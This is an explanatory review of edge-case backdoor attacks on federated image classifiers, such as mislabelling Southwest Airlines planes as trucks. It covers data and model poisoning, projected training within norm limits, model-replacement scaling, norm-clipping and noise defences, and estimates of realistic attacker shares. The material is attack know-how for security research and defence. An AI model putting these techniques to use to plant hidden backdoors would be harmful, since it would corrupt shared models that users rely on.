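# Edge-case backdoors in image classifiers: how mislabelled rare images get in and how well defences detect them

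## Backdoors and training on data that nobody can inspect

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Take one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including airplanes, birds, cars and trucks. It labels ordinary aircraft "airplane", and its error rate on ordinary pictures is typical. But it labels Southwest Airlines planes "truck", because someone trained it to make this mistake.

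Researchers call such a planted mistake a backdoor. It is introduced during training and makes a model give a chosen wrong output on chosen inputs while working normally otherwise. The Southwest example comes from *Attack of the Tails* by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020). They downloaded 245 photographs of the airline's planes and shrank them to the 32-by-32-pixel format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images that contains no Southwest planes. They set aside 49 photographs for testing. Adding copies of every picture rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gave them 784 training images and 196 test images, all of which they labelled "truck". They call the result an edge-case backdoor because it targets natural pictures that are very rare in the training data, though a person would classify them easily.

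Earlier backdoors mostly relied on an artificial mark. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack in which the attacker stamps a small pattern, in one version a single pixel, on some training pictures and changes their labels. To make the trained model misclassify a picture, the attacker must stamp the same pattern on it. A backdoor for Southwest planes can be set off by any passenger's holiday photo of one, without the attacker altering the photo. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls backdoors that respond to unaltered inputs "semantic".

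Both kinds of backdoor are hard to notice when a developer tests the network only on clean images. For the single-pixel version, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than a normal network's, and in some cases slightly lower.

### Poisoned data and poisoned models

An attacker can get a backdoor into a model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for instance by adding pictures of planes labelled "truck", and the training procedure runs as its designers intended. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or changes the model's parameters directly. An attacker who can only poison the data is called a black-box attacker, and one who can also poison the model is called a white-box attacker.

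If a company trains a model on its own machines, an outsider can usually do no more than poison the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes even poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world, since they require control over part of the training process. The real cases it documents concern a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None involves an image classifier, and the Southwest experiment ran in a simulation. The threat is still worth taking seriously because one way of training gives strangers control over part of the process by design.

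### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave that way of training its name, federated learning. They were thinking of phones. A phone holds photographs and typed messages that would be very useful for training, and that its owner would rather not upload. So the data stay on the device and the model travels. The devices are the clients, and a central server coordinates them. McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds:

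1. The server picks some clients at random and sends each a copy of the current model. In the Southwest experiment it picked 10 of 200.
2. Each client trains its copy for a short time on its own data, which leaves it with a slightly different model.
3. Each client sends back its update, meaning the difference between the model it now has and the model it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the current model and begins the next round.

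A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, so "difference" and "average" have their plain arithmetical meaning here. Write $w$ for the current model, $w_i$ for the model that client $i$ has after training, $n_i$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $n_S$ for the total held by all the clients in this round's selection $S$. The new model is

$$w_{next} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w)$$

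A client with twice as much data therefore counts twice as much.

Suppose ten clients take part and each holds 250 images, so every fraction $n_i/n_S$ is 250/2,500, or one tenth. One of the model's weights is currently 0.500. Five honest clients raise it by 0.02, four honest clients lower it by 0.02, and the tenth client, an attacker, raises it by 0.30. The changes add up to 0.32, and a tenth of that is 0.032, so the weight moves to 0.532 instead of the 0.800 the attacker wanted.

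Averaging has diluted the attack tenfold, and in the next round the server will probably pick ten other clients, whose training may pull the weight back. This is why simple data poisoning did poorly in early experiments on federated learning. A white-box attacker has an obvious remedy, which is to send a change of 3.0 instead of 0.30, so that the weight lands at 0.802. (The usual name for this is model replacement.)

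A dishonest client could also gain influence under this formula by claiming an enormous dataset, because the server cannot count the client's images. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences of this kind, therefore uses a version that gives every selected client the same weight, whatever it reports about its data.

### What the operator of the server can check

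In the simplest set-up, the server receives each client's update separately. Its operator can measure an update's size, compare it with the others, or run the returned model on test pictures. The operator cannot see the images and labels that produced the update, so only the client can check that the pictures labelled "truck" show trucks.

Some systems hide even the individual updates, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which researchers reconstructed clients' private data from their updates. To prevent this, the systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server recover the sum of the updates and nothing else. Each client adds a random mask to its update before sending it, and the protocol generates the masks so that they cancel when the server adds everything up. With two clients, one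 might add 417 to its number and the other subtract 417, so the server gets the correct total without seeing either original number.

In the example, the operator would learn that the ten changes to the weight add up to 0.32, but not that one client contributed 0.30 of it. The total would be the same if every client had raised the weight by 0.032. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation helps the attacker, because no one can spot an unusual update or trace it to its sender. Any defence that inspects updates one by one must either give up secure aggregation or add more cryptography. In the protocol of Lycklama and colleagues, for example, each client proves that its update stays within a size limit without revealing the update.

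Even if the operator can read every update, picking out the malicious one is still hard because honest updates differ a good deal among themselves. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's images amount to a random draw from one common pool. Data on phones are non-IID because one person photographs birds, another photographs trucks, and a third has thousands of pictures while others have a few dozen. Training on birds moves the weights in a different direction from training on trucks.

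Experimenters reproduce this in one of two ways. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, records who wrote each one, so each writer can serve as a client with distinct handwriting. CIFAR-10 images have no owners, so experimenters divide them unevenly among clients. For each class, they draw the clients' shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate proportions that add up to one, so a client may get many trucks and few birds. The amount of data also matters, since Wang and colleagues found that the models of clients with more images generally moved further from the starting model in the first round of their CIFAR-10 simulation.

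Unusual data are much of the reason for training on phones, so better engineering could not remove this spread without losing much of the benefit. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued, a server can get that benefit only by accepting honest models that diverge widely from the current one, including some that perform badly. An attacker's model then only has to stay within the range of the more unusual honest models.

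### Two measures of success, and a baseline

Researchers report two figures for a backdoor attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. A competent attacker leaves it almost unchanged, because a sudden fall would alert the operator. Attack success rate is the share of backdoor images that the model gives the attacker's label, measured on images the attacker held out of training. Several papers call it backdoor accuracy, which can mislead because a higher value means that the model misclassifies more of these images. If a model labels 147 of the 196 Southwest test images "truck", the attack success rate is 75%.

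The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier made the same mistake before the attack. The classifier in the Southwest experiment had an accuracy of 77.68% before the attack, so it already mislabelled more than one in five ordinary pictures, and it very likely mistook some planes in unfamiliar colours for trucks. If it did so for 20 of the 196 images, for example, about 10 of the 75 percentage points would not be due to the attack.

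*Mithridates* (2023), which sets out a way to audit training pipelines for backdoors, recommends running the test for a backdoor on the unpoisoned model first. Two published results show why that baseline matters. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried plain data poisoning with a pixel pattern, the share of marked images that the model labelled "bird" stayed at 10%. One image in ten in that dataset is a bird, so the attack had no effect. Dao and colleagues measured an attack that computes its trigger pattern by optimisation, and it scored up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any data had been poisoned, because the pattern already resembled features of the target class. That attack is not an edge-case attack, but the same baseline test is useful for edge-case attacks and takes little extra work.

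### From green cars to Southwest planes

Edge-case backdoors were the third step in a debate that began with a 2018 paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which introduced model poisoning as a new class of attack. Its best-known example was a classifier that labelled green cars "bird". The paper simulated 100 clients, with ten of them selected per round, and only the attacker's data included green cars. When a single attacker was selected in a single round, model poisoning raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then gradually declined. Data poisoning alone failed under the same conditions. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well with model poisoning as one who controlled 20% did with data poisoning.

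The headline figure is based on narrow evidence. CIFAR-10 has only 30 green cars. The attacker trained on 27 of them, and the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested a backdoor that used cars photographed in front of striped walls, and it worked better than the one that used green cars. They guessed that green cars were closer to what honest clients had in their own data, so honest training was more likely to overwrite the mistake.

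Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) gave a sceptical answer in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used EMNIST digits from 3,383 writers and tried to make the model read the 7s of certain writers as 1s. Unlike earlier researchers, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack. Success depended heavily on how many clients the attacker controlled, and fell off when that was below 1% of the total. Two simple measures on the server, shrinking oversized updates to a fixed limit and adding a little random noise, largely stopped the attacks that still worked and barely affected main-task accuracy. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the experiment in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* and got a similar result. After 300 rounds, their attack success rate was around 88% without a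 defence and 16% with both measures in place. Sun and colleagues noted that a cleverer attacker might do better within the same size limit.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". They kept the task of turning 7s into 1s but took the 7s from ARDIS, a collection of digits from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, in handwriting that EMNIST does not contain. Honest clients had no such 7s, so their updates did not correct the error, and a white-box attacker who kept each update small got the backdoor past both defences that had worked in 2019. When the experimenters gave honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare images, the attack weakened, much as the 2018 guess about green cars would predict.

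The 2019 and 2020 papers seem to contradict each other because they tested attacks on different kinds of target. Lycklama and colleagues later tested both kinds under the same type of limit on update size. The limit blocked attacks on ordinary 7s and green cars as long as the attacker controlled only a few of the clients in each round. For Swedish 7s and Southwest planes, it stopped an attacker who took part once but not one who took part repeatedly.

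## What makes an image an edge case

Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how rare its target images are, so it matters what "rare" means and how an attacker could measure it. Wang and colleagues give a formal definition. Suppose the ordinary images for a task come from a probability distribution $P_X$, which assigns every possible image $x$ some probability of turning up. A set of labelled images is a $p$-edge-case set if

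$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ in the set,}$$

where $p$ is a small number greater than zero. The low-probability part of a distribution is its tail, hence the title *Attack of the Tails*. The labels play no part in the condition. A set of Southwest photographs is an edge-case set whether its labels are "airplane" or "truck", and it becomes an attack only when someone attaches the wrong ones.

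The definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how to describe an image or what value $p$ should take. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible pictures, and the probability of any particular one is almost zero, even if it shows an ordinary bird. In practice, $P_X(x)$ has to mean a probability density, which measures how concentrated the distribution is around $x$. Which images count as close to $x$ depends on how we describe them. Two photographs of the same plane against different skies are far apart if we compare them pixel by pixel, but close together if we compare wings and engines.

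### Rare but not foreign

Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$. Images that the distribution could never produce are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which earlier research they cite found easier to detect than tail images. For example, a detector has a good chance of flagging a handwritten digit sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles, because the digit is unlike anything in the training data. A Southwest plane has the same wings and outline as other planes, so the detector would have to distinguish it by its paint.

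The formula does not exclude foreign images, because an image with probability zero also satisfies $P_X(x) \le p$ for any positive $p$. The intended condition is presumably $0 < P_X(x) \le p$.

The reason for the exclusion also needs qualifying in federated learning, where the server never sees the images. Its operator can detect foreign images only if training on them changes the update in a recognisable way. There is some evidence that it does. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025), malicious clients trained a CIFAR-10 model on handwritten digits, and two existing filters detected the resulting updates until the attackers disguised them.

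It is less clear whether the original attack images are in-distribution. Wang and colleagues say that they all are, and also that none of them exists in the original datasets. Both statements can be true if $P_X$ describes the world rather than the dataset. CIFAR-10 is a sample of photographs that could have included a Southwest jet but happened not to. On this reading, Southwest planes have a small positive probability.

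This reading fits the Swedish 7s less well. EMNIST's digits come from forms that people in the United States filled in for the standards institute NIST, so sampling more of those forms would never have produced a priest's entry in a parish register. If $P_X$ stands for the process that produced EMNIST, the Swedish digits have probability zero and the definition was meant to exclude them. If it stands for all the handwritten digits that somebody might want a computer to read, they qualify as edge cases.

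### Scoring candidates by density

An attacker with a pile of candidate images needs some way to check that they are rare. The method that Wang and colleagues propose relies on the classifier's internal description of an image instead of its pixels:

1. Take a classifier that has already learned the task, and a supply of ordinary images.
2. Run the ordinary images through the classifier and record the outputs of its last hidden layer. This turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$, from which the network computes its choice of label.
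3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists, with one component per class. Each component is a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread, so a digit classifier gets ten clouds.
4. Run each candidate through the classifier, compute the density of the mixture at its $z$, and drop the candidates that score too high.

In symbols, the density is

$$\hat p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

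where $K$ is the number of classes, $\pi_k$ is the weight of cloud $k$, and $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$ is the height at $z$ of a bell curve with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. (In the preprint they use the penultimate layer, as described here. The conference version has "last layer", which would normally mean just one number per class.)

This requires the current model and ordinary images. An attacker in federated learning can get both, since the server sends the model to every selected client and ordinary images are easy to find.

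Densities can be very small, so the scores are their natural logarithms. With one feature and one cloud whose standard deviation is 1, an image two standard deviations from the centre scores about −2.9, and one 20 standard deviations away scores about −201.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared the scores of MNIST's test digits with those of the ARDIS training digits, on a scale from about −200 to 0. The MNIST digits scored much higher, so the researchers concluded that ARDIS could safely serve as an edge-case set.

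Recognition rates support this. A convolutional network (the usual kind for images) trained on MNIST read 99.2% of MNIST's test digits correctly, but only 58.8% of those in ARDIS. A network trained on ARDIS read 98.6% of the ARDIS digits correctly. The Swedish digits are therefore legible, but a network does badly on them if it hasn't been trained on similar handwriting.

Wang and colleagues describe edge cases as inputs that a federated model would normally classify correctly. The 58.8% figure makes this doubtful for many ARDIS digits. The 7s were among the digits that lowered the figure, but the MNIST-trained network tended to misread them as 2s. Because the attacker's label was "1", these errors would not by themselves inflate the attack success rate.

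### The reviewer's objection

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper called the construction "loosely defined" and asked whether essentially any data from outside MNIST would pass the density test, such as CIFAR, EMNIST or even adversarially crafted data. EMNIST is a weak example, because its digits and MNIST's both come from NIST's handwriting collections. Otherwise the objection seems right. A photograph of a frog or an image of random noise would very likely land far from all ten clouds. A low score shows that an image is not a common digit, but it does not show whether the image is a rare digit or not a digit at all.

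A lower cut-off might in principle help by keeping the images that score below ordinary digits but above frogs. But the mixture has no data from that region, so its scores there mostly reflect the assumption that the clouds are bell-shaped.

The Swedish 7 is a better target than the frog because someone might run a digit reader on a parish register. Hardly anyone would give a digit reader a picture of a frog, so a backdoor that responds to frogs would do little harm. Predicting how people will use the classifier takes judgement and can't be done with a density score. Wang and colleagues assembled their image sets by hand, then used the test to check their choice.

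Another NeurIPS reviewer had the opposite worry, that the images might not be rare enough. Part of the paper's theory concerns backdoors hidden in regions of "exponentially small measure", and this reviewer asked how reasonable it was to assume that the real image sets lie in such regions. The ARDIS comparison cannot settle the question, because it shows that individual Swedish digits have a low density under a fitted model but doesn't measure what share of all digits look like them. Both reviewers kept their positive ratings.

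For an attacker, an image is usefully rare if the honest clients in the particular federation don't hold similar images with correct labels, since training on those would undo the mistake. This sense of "rare" is narrower than the formal one. A group of Swedish archives that trained a digit reader together would have plenty of 7s from church records, so the edge case there might be an American 7.

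### The three image sets

The Southwest set's 784 training images are rotated copies of 196 photographs, and its 196 test images are rotated copies of 49 others. Wang and colleagues divided the photographs before rotating them, so no photograph appears in both the training and test sets.

ARDIS draws on about 15,000 church records, and Wang and colleagues used the subset that matches MNIST's format. According to the ARDIS project page, this subset has 6,600 training images and 1,000 test images. Of the training images, 660 are 7s. The experimenters picked 66 of these at random, labelled them "1" and mixed them with 100 ordinary EMNIST digits, so edge cases made up 40% of the mixture. They report using 1,000 test images, but that is the size of the whole test set, which includes all ten digits. The subset has 760 images of each digit, so only about 100 of the test images are 7s.

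The third set targets ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Wang and colleagues downloaded 167 photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume and drew the wrong label at random from the 1,000 categories. They report a split into 67 training and 33 test photographs, which adds up to 100, not 167. Rotation increased these to 268 and 132, which is consistent with a starting total of 100. ImageNet has no category for Cretan dress, so the correct label is unclear. The set illustrates Wang and colleagues' expectation that such attacks would cause failures mostly for small groups, such as particular ethnic groups or people whose handwriting is uncommon in the United States.

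Sets of this size are enough to show that the attack can work. If a model labels unseen Southwest photographs "truck" and still gets ordinary planes right, it has learned something about the airline's planes beyond the 196 training photographs. But the sets are too small for fine comparisons. If the attack success rate were 75% on 196 independent test photographs, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. Four rotations of one photograph are not independent, however. If the model always treated all four alike, there would effectively be 49 photographs and the margin would be about 12 points, so a drop from 75% to 68% with a defence might be due to chance. The error bars in Wang and colleagues' comparison of defences come from three repeated experiments, so they reflect chance in the training and not the choice of photographs.

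Three quarters of the test images also show a plane turned on its end or upside down, which is unusual whatever the airline. The model may have partly learned to label planes at odd angles as trucks. Testing the upright photographs separately, along with rotated planes from other airlines, would show how much of the effect is due to the Southwest paint.

Three hand-picked sets also cannot show how an attack's success changes with rarity. Measuring that would require many sets at known distances from the ordinary data. Other researchers, including Lycklama and colleagues, have reused the Southwest and ARDIS images, so agreement between papers is weaker evidence than if each team had collected its own images.

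### Four kinds of backdoor input

Edge cases are easy to confuse with other backdoor inputs, partly because researchers use the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" in conflicting ways. Take a photograph with a small square stamped in one corner. Xu and colleagues class this as an in-distribution backdoor, because the underlying photograph belongs to the main task. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, call corner patches out-of-distribution, because they do not fit the content of the picture. Dao and colleagues list edge-case attacks as a type of trigger beside fixed, dynamic and distributed patterns, although an edge-case attacker adds no pattern to anything. Describing the inputs themselves avoids the muddle:

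| Backdoor input | Example | Do honest clients hold similar images? | Does one of the model's labels fit? | Must someone alter the input? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tail image | Southwest plane, labelled "truck" | Hardly ever | Yes | No |
| Far-OOD image | Handwritten digit sent to a CIFAR-10 model | No | No | No |
| Common image with a natural feature | Green car, labelled "bird" | Yes | Yes | No |
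| Image with an added pixel pattern | Any picture with a stamped pixel | Yes, without the pattern | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters because it determines what the attacker gains from poisoning the model. An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that cause an unpoisoned model to misclassify it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that anyone who can stamp a pattern on the input could use an adversarial example instead of poisoning the model.

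A backdoor that responds to unaltered images can save an attacker a lot of work. In one published example, an attacker wants cars to interpret a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor makes every car running the model misread the advertisement with no further work by the attacker, who would otherwise have to modify hundreds of billboards in public view.

Edge-case backdoors, such as the one for Southwest planes, are harder to distinguish from semantic backdoors, such as the one for green cars. The NeurIPS reviewer who criticised the density test also asked how edge-case backdoors differ from earlier semantic ones, such as a backdoor for cars with racing stripes. Both kinds respond to unaltered photographs, so an edge-case backdoor is best thought of as a semantic backdoor triggered by rare images. An attacker could use the blue sky behind a plane as a natural feature, but such pictures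 are common, while a plane in the colours of an airline that no client has photographed is rare.

The number of images of a given kind does not always determine whether they are edge cases. CIFAR-10 has only 30 green cars, but apart from the paint they look like the thousands of other cars that honest clients hold with the correct label, and they would probably score close to those cars in a density test.

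More recent work has also used natural features that are not rare. Herath and colleagues used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces in a hair-colour classifier's training images, then relabelled those images. The backdoor is meant to activate when someone wears real sunglasses. Because sunglasses are common, this attack belongs in the same category as the green-car attack, even though the attacker has to edit the training images.

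The far-OOD attack uses trigger images that don't resemble honest clients' data. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a system for reading traffic signs, roadside trees or house numbers could serve as the trigger. Wang and colleagues preferred edge-case images because they still belong to the main task's distribution, but Xu and colleagues see this as a weakness, since a model that generalises well may classify such images correctly, making the backdoor less effective. For example, when honest clients train on ordinary planes, they strengthen the link between wings and the label "airplane", which can help the model classify a Southwest jet correctly. CIFAR-10 has no class for handwritten digits, so honest training doesn't counteract a backdoor triggered by digits in the same way.

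How much this weakens the attack probably depends on the model. The classifier in the Southwest experiment was not very accurate, and networks trained on MNIST do badly on Swedish digits, so the published attacks only had to overcome fairly weak generalisation. A model first trained on hundreds of millions of photographs from the web would very likely classify Southwest planes correctly already. The attacker would then have to override a correct classification that training on correctly labelled images keeps reinforcing, or find rarer images.

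A more capable network can be easier to backdoor. When Wang and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, the Southwest backdoor became easier to insert. Halving the width made the backdoor harder to insert but also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

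## How mislabelled rare images enter the shared model

An attacker who has photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck" still has to make them affect the shared model, which averages updates from many clients. Wang and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each requiring more control over the client's device than the last.

### Ordinary training on a poisoned mixture

The simplest attack needs only black-box access. The attacker replaces the client's data with a mix of correctly labelled ordinary images and mislabelled rare ones, then lets the client's software train on it as usual. In the Southwest experiment, the attacker's client used the same learning rate and made the same number of passes through its data as the honest clients.

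The client runs the server's own training procedure on mislabelled rare images and sends the server the resulting update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that federated learning frameworks did not verify whether clients had trained correctly, but such a check would not catch this update, because only the labels are wrong.

Averaging dilutes the attacker's update, so the backdoor builds up only if the attacker takes part repeatedly. The update also tends to be large, probably because the labels contradict what the model has already learned about planes, so training has to move the weights a long way to fit them. A server that discards updates far from the others will often discard this one.

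The usual measure of an update's size is its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. An update that changes one weight by 3, another by 4 and nothing else has a norm of 5.

### Training inside a ball

A white-box attacker can keep the norm down. The attacker first chooses a budget $\delta$, the largest norm that the update may have. All the models within distance $\delta$ of the current model $w$ form a ball around it. The client trains on the same kind of mixture as before, but from time to time the attacker checks how far its model $w_i$ has moved. If the distance exceeds $\delta$, the attacker pulls the model straight back to the surface of the ball:

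$$w_i \leftarrow w + \delta \, \frac{w_i - w}{\lVert w_i - w \rVert}$$

Training then resumes from there. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD.

The attacker could instead train freely and shrink the update once at the end, which would satisfy the same limit. But the shrunken model would be a point somewhere between the original model and the poisoned one, and it might not contain the backdoor. Pulling the model back during training lets the later steps repair the damage, so the attacker ends up with a model that has learned both tasks as well as the limit allows. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried a softer version, in which they added a penalty for looking unusual to the quantity that the client minimises.)

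The server receives an update with a norm of at most $\delta$. Wang and colleagues suggest setting $\delta$ to a guess at the largest norm the server accepts. If the guess is too low, the model has little room to learn the backdoor. If it is too high, the attack is only slightly weakened when the server shrinks oversized updates, since they keep their direction, but the round is wasted when the server discards them. Even an exact guess does not stop the update from being diluted when the server averages it with others.

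### Replacing the shared model

The most demanding attack combines projection with model replacement, the trick of sending an inflated update to cancel out the averaging. Call the attacker's client $a$, its model $w_a$ and its number of images $n_a$. Instead of $w_a$, it sends

$$w + \frac{n_S}{n_a}\,(w_a - w)$$

When the server averages, it multiplies this client's update by $n_a/n_S$. The two fractions cancel, and the new shared model is

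$$w_{next} = w_a + \sum_{i \in S,\; i \neq a} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w)$$

The sum contains only the honest clients' changes. These are small or mostly cancel out once the model has nearly converged, so the shared model becomes almost identical to the attacker's.

Suppose again that ten clients hold 250 images each. The scale factor is 2,500/250 = 10. If the server accepts updates with a norm of up to 2, the attacker's update can have a norm of at most 0.2 before scaling.

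Scaling changes where the shared model ends up, even though it doesn't let the attacker move the model further. Averaging cuts an update of norm 2 to 0.2, so either attack can move the shared model by at most 0.2. With projection alone, the attacker builds a working backdoor at a distance of up to 2, and the shared model moves a tenth of the way there, where the backdoor may not work yet. With replacement, the attacker has to find a working backdoor within 0.2 of the current model, which is harder, but the shared model then lands almost exactly on it.

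Replacement can fail in several ways:

- **The model is still changing quickly.** Early in training the honest clients' changes are large and do not cancel, so the shared model lands somewhere else. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attack could work in any round but did better near convergence.
- **The attacker misjudges the scale.** The server does not tell clients how much data the others hold, so the attacker has to estimate $n_S$. An estimate of half the true value takes the shared model only halfway. This need not be fatal, since in a word-prediction experiment Bagdasaryan and colleagues got high success rates with less than full scaling.
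- **The server averages differently.** In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the factor was 100 even though only ten clients took part in each round, because the server applied only a tenth of the average.
- **Two attackers turn up in the same round.** If each sends a fully scaled update, the shared model overshoots to twice the intended distance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had them divide one update between them.

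Researchers disagree about whether scaling is practical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that it did not affect accuracy on ordinary images. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that it can affect this accuracy significantly, and concluded that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should never use it. Their objection probably applies less to Wang and colleagues' version, because projection keeps even the scaled update within a limit.

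### How much of the mixture should be rare

All three attacks depend on the proportion of rare images in the attacker's data. Wang and colleagues varied this proportion in the Southwest experiment, with a black-box attacker who took part once every ten rounds. They recorded the final attack success rate and compared the norm of the attacker's update with those of honest clients. The backdoor was weak when the attacker's data contained too few Southwest planes, and also when it contained only Southwest planes.

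The first result is unsurprising. The second probably occurs because a model can fit a set in which every label is "truck" by favouring "truck" for any picture. Honest clients hold many pictures that this bias would misclassify, so their training would soon correct it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues met a similar problem with their pixel-pattern backdoor. They had to train the attacker's model on 20,000 ordinary images to teach it which pictures not to mislabel, because with fewer it labelled most pictures "bird".

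The paper is inconsistent about whether a set of only rare examples can work better than a mixture. In an appendix to the preprint, Wang and colleagues report that the purely rare set did slightly better in one task, and they guess that this backdoor was easy to insert. The task number they give is for the Southwest task, which would contradict their main text, but the heading and graphs in that part of the appendix concern two other tasks, the Swedish 7s and a set of tweets about a film director. The task number is therefore probably an error, and the best proportion of rare examples varies from task to task. They also note that the purely rare set changed the model a great deal, which makes the update conspicuous, so they used mixtures for every task.

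Nobody has established a general rule for the proportion of rare images in the mixture. Wang and colleagues write that all their attacks perform well when rare images make up more than half of it, but they used only 40% for the Swedish 7s. Dao and colleagues poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64, or about 31%, and the edge-case attack still did very well on handwriting.

### How often the attacker has to take part

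Wang and colleagues tested two patterns of attacker participation, both with the black-box attack on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-frequency version, a single attacker took part every round, or every 10, 20 or 100 rounds. In the fixed-pool version, the attacker controlled 1, 2, 4 or 10 of the 200 clients (0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%) and could take part only when the server randomly picked one of them.

The two versions can be compared by the share of updates that the attacker supplies. An attacker who controls 1% of the clients supplies, on average, 1% of the updates, however many clients the server picks per round. Larger rounds are more likely to include one of the attacker's clients, but each update carries less weight. For most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used one attacker every ten rounds. With ten clients per round, that is one update in 100, the same share as an attacker who controls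 two clients out of 200 would supply on average.

The regular timing is still a simplification. With two attackers among 200 clients, a given round has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and about one in twenty gaps between attacks will last 30 rounds or more. Honest training can undo part of the backdoor during a long gap.

In both versions, the backdoor grew more slowly when the attacker participated less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that even an attacker who rarely takes part will eventually insert the backdoor if training runs long enough. This is hard to refute, because any failed run can be called too short. At a frequency of 0.01, the attacker gets only five turns in 500 rounds, the length of most of their CIFAR-10 runs. A low attack success rate after so few turns could also come largely from mistakes the model was already making.

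Later experiments give a better idea of how quickly the attack works. Lycklama and colleagues put one attacker in every round and had the server limit the size of updates. The attack success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for the Swedish 7s, but only after 500 rounds for the Southwest planes. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10% of the clients, ten times the share in the usual Southwest set-up, and picked clients at random for 300 rounds, with plain averaging. Over the last 30 rounds, the success rate averaged 91.6% on handwriting and 46.6% on CIFAR-10. The two teams used different networks and settings, so the comparison is rough, but both found handwriting much easier to attack.

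Lycklama and colleagues also compared data poisoning with model poisoning under the size limit, and report that data poisoning came within 50% of the success rate of model poisoning. They describe the two as similarly effective for rare images, but the gap could still be considerable. Their evidence better supports the broader point that an attacker who takes part often enough can insert this kind of backdoor without breaking into the training software.

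### How many phones that would take

All these results come from simulations with at most a few thousand clients, where 1% is a few dozen at most. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part consistently, which they estimate would mean hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. They consider this out of reach for most attackers, so they regard repeated attacks on rare images as a minor concern in practice.

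Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue for even lower limits in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They estimate that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of clients, and could manipulate the updates of at most about 0.01%, because manipulating updates requires breaking into each device. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations, these limits would be a million and 100,000 phones.

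Their case rests on the cost of controlling many phones. An attacker could buy 100,000 phones for $2.5 million, at about $25 each, or could rent or build a network of hacked ones. Either way, the attacker would have to avoid anti-malware checks and might need skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the app. A team with such access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of clients, but would probably also control the server and so not need this attack.

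The ceilings are expert judgements drawn from surveys and discussions, and nobody has measured them. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but also had some stake in the answer. Their experiments test attacks that lower a model's accuracy across the board, so the finding that such attacks do little harm at these shares does not extend to backdoors, which leave overall accuracy intact. The ceilings still apply to backdoors, because hacking a phone costs the same whatever the attacker uses it for.

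Fake clients might be cheaper than hacked phones. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks that lower accuracy, cites two earlier proposals for injecting fake clients and notes that this becomes less practical where the system verifies participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the system verifies participants. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before deploying federated learning.

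Research on attacks mostly assumes far larger shares. For example, *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoor defences, uses 20 clients, of which up to eight are malicious. The table converts each set-up into a share of updates, and then into a number of phones in a federation of one billion.

| Set-up | Attackers' share of updates | Equivalent number of phones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, largest case | 40% | 400 million |
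| Dao and colleagues | 10% | 100 million |
| Lycklama and colleagues, Swedish 7s, one attacker in every round | 3.3% | 33 million |
| Lycklama and colleagues, Southwest planes, one attacker in every round | 2.5% | 25 million |
| Wang and colleagues, one attacker every 10 rounds | 1% | 10 million |
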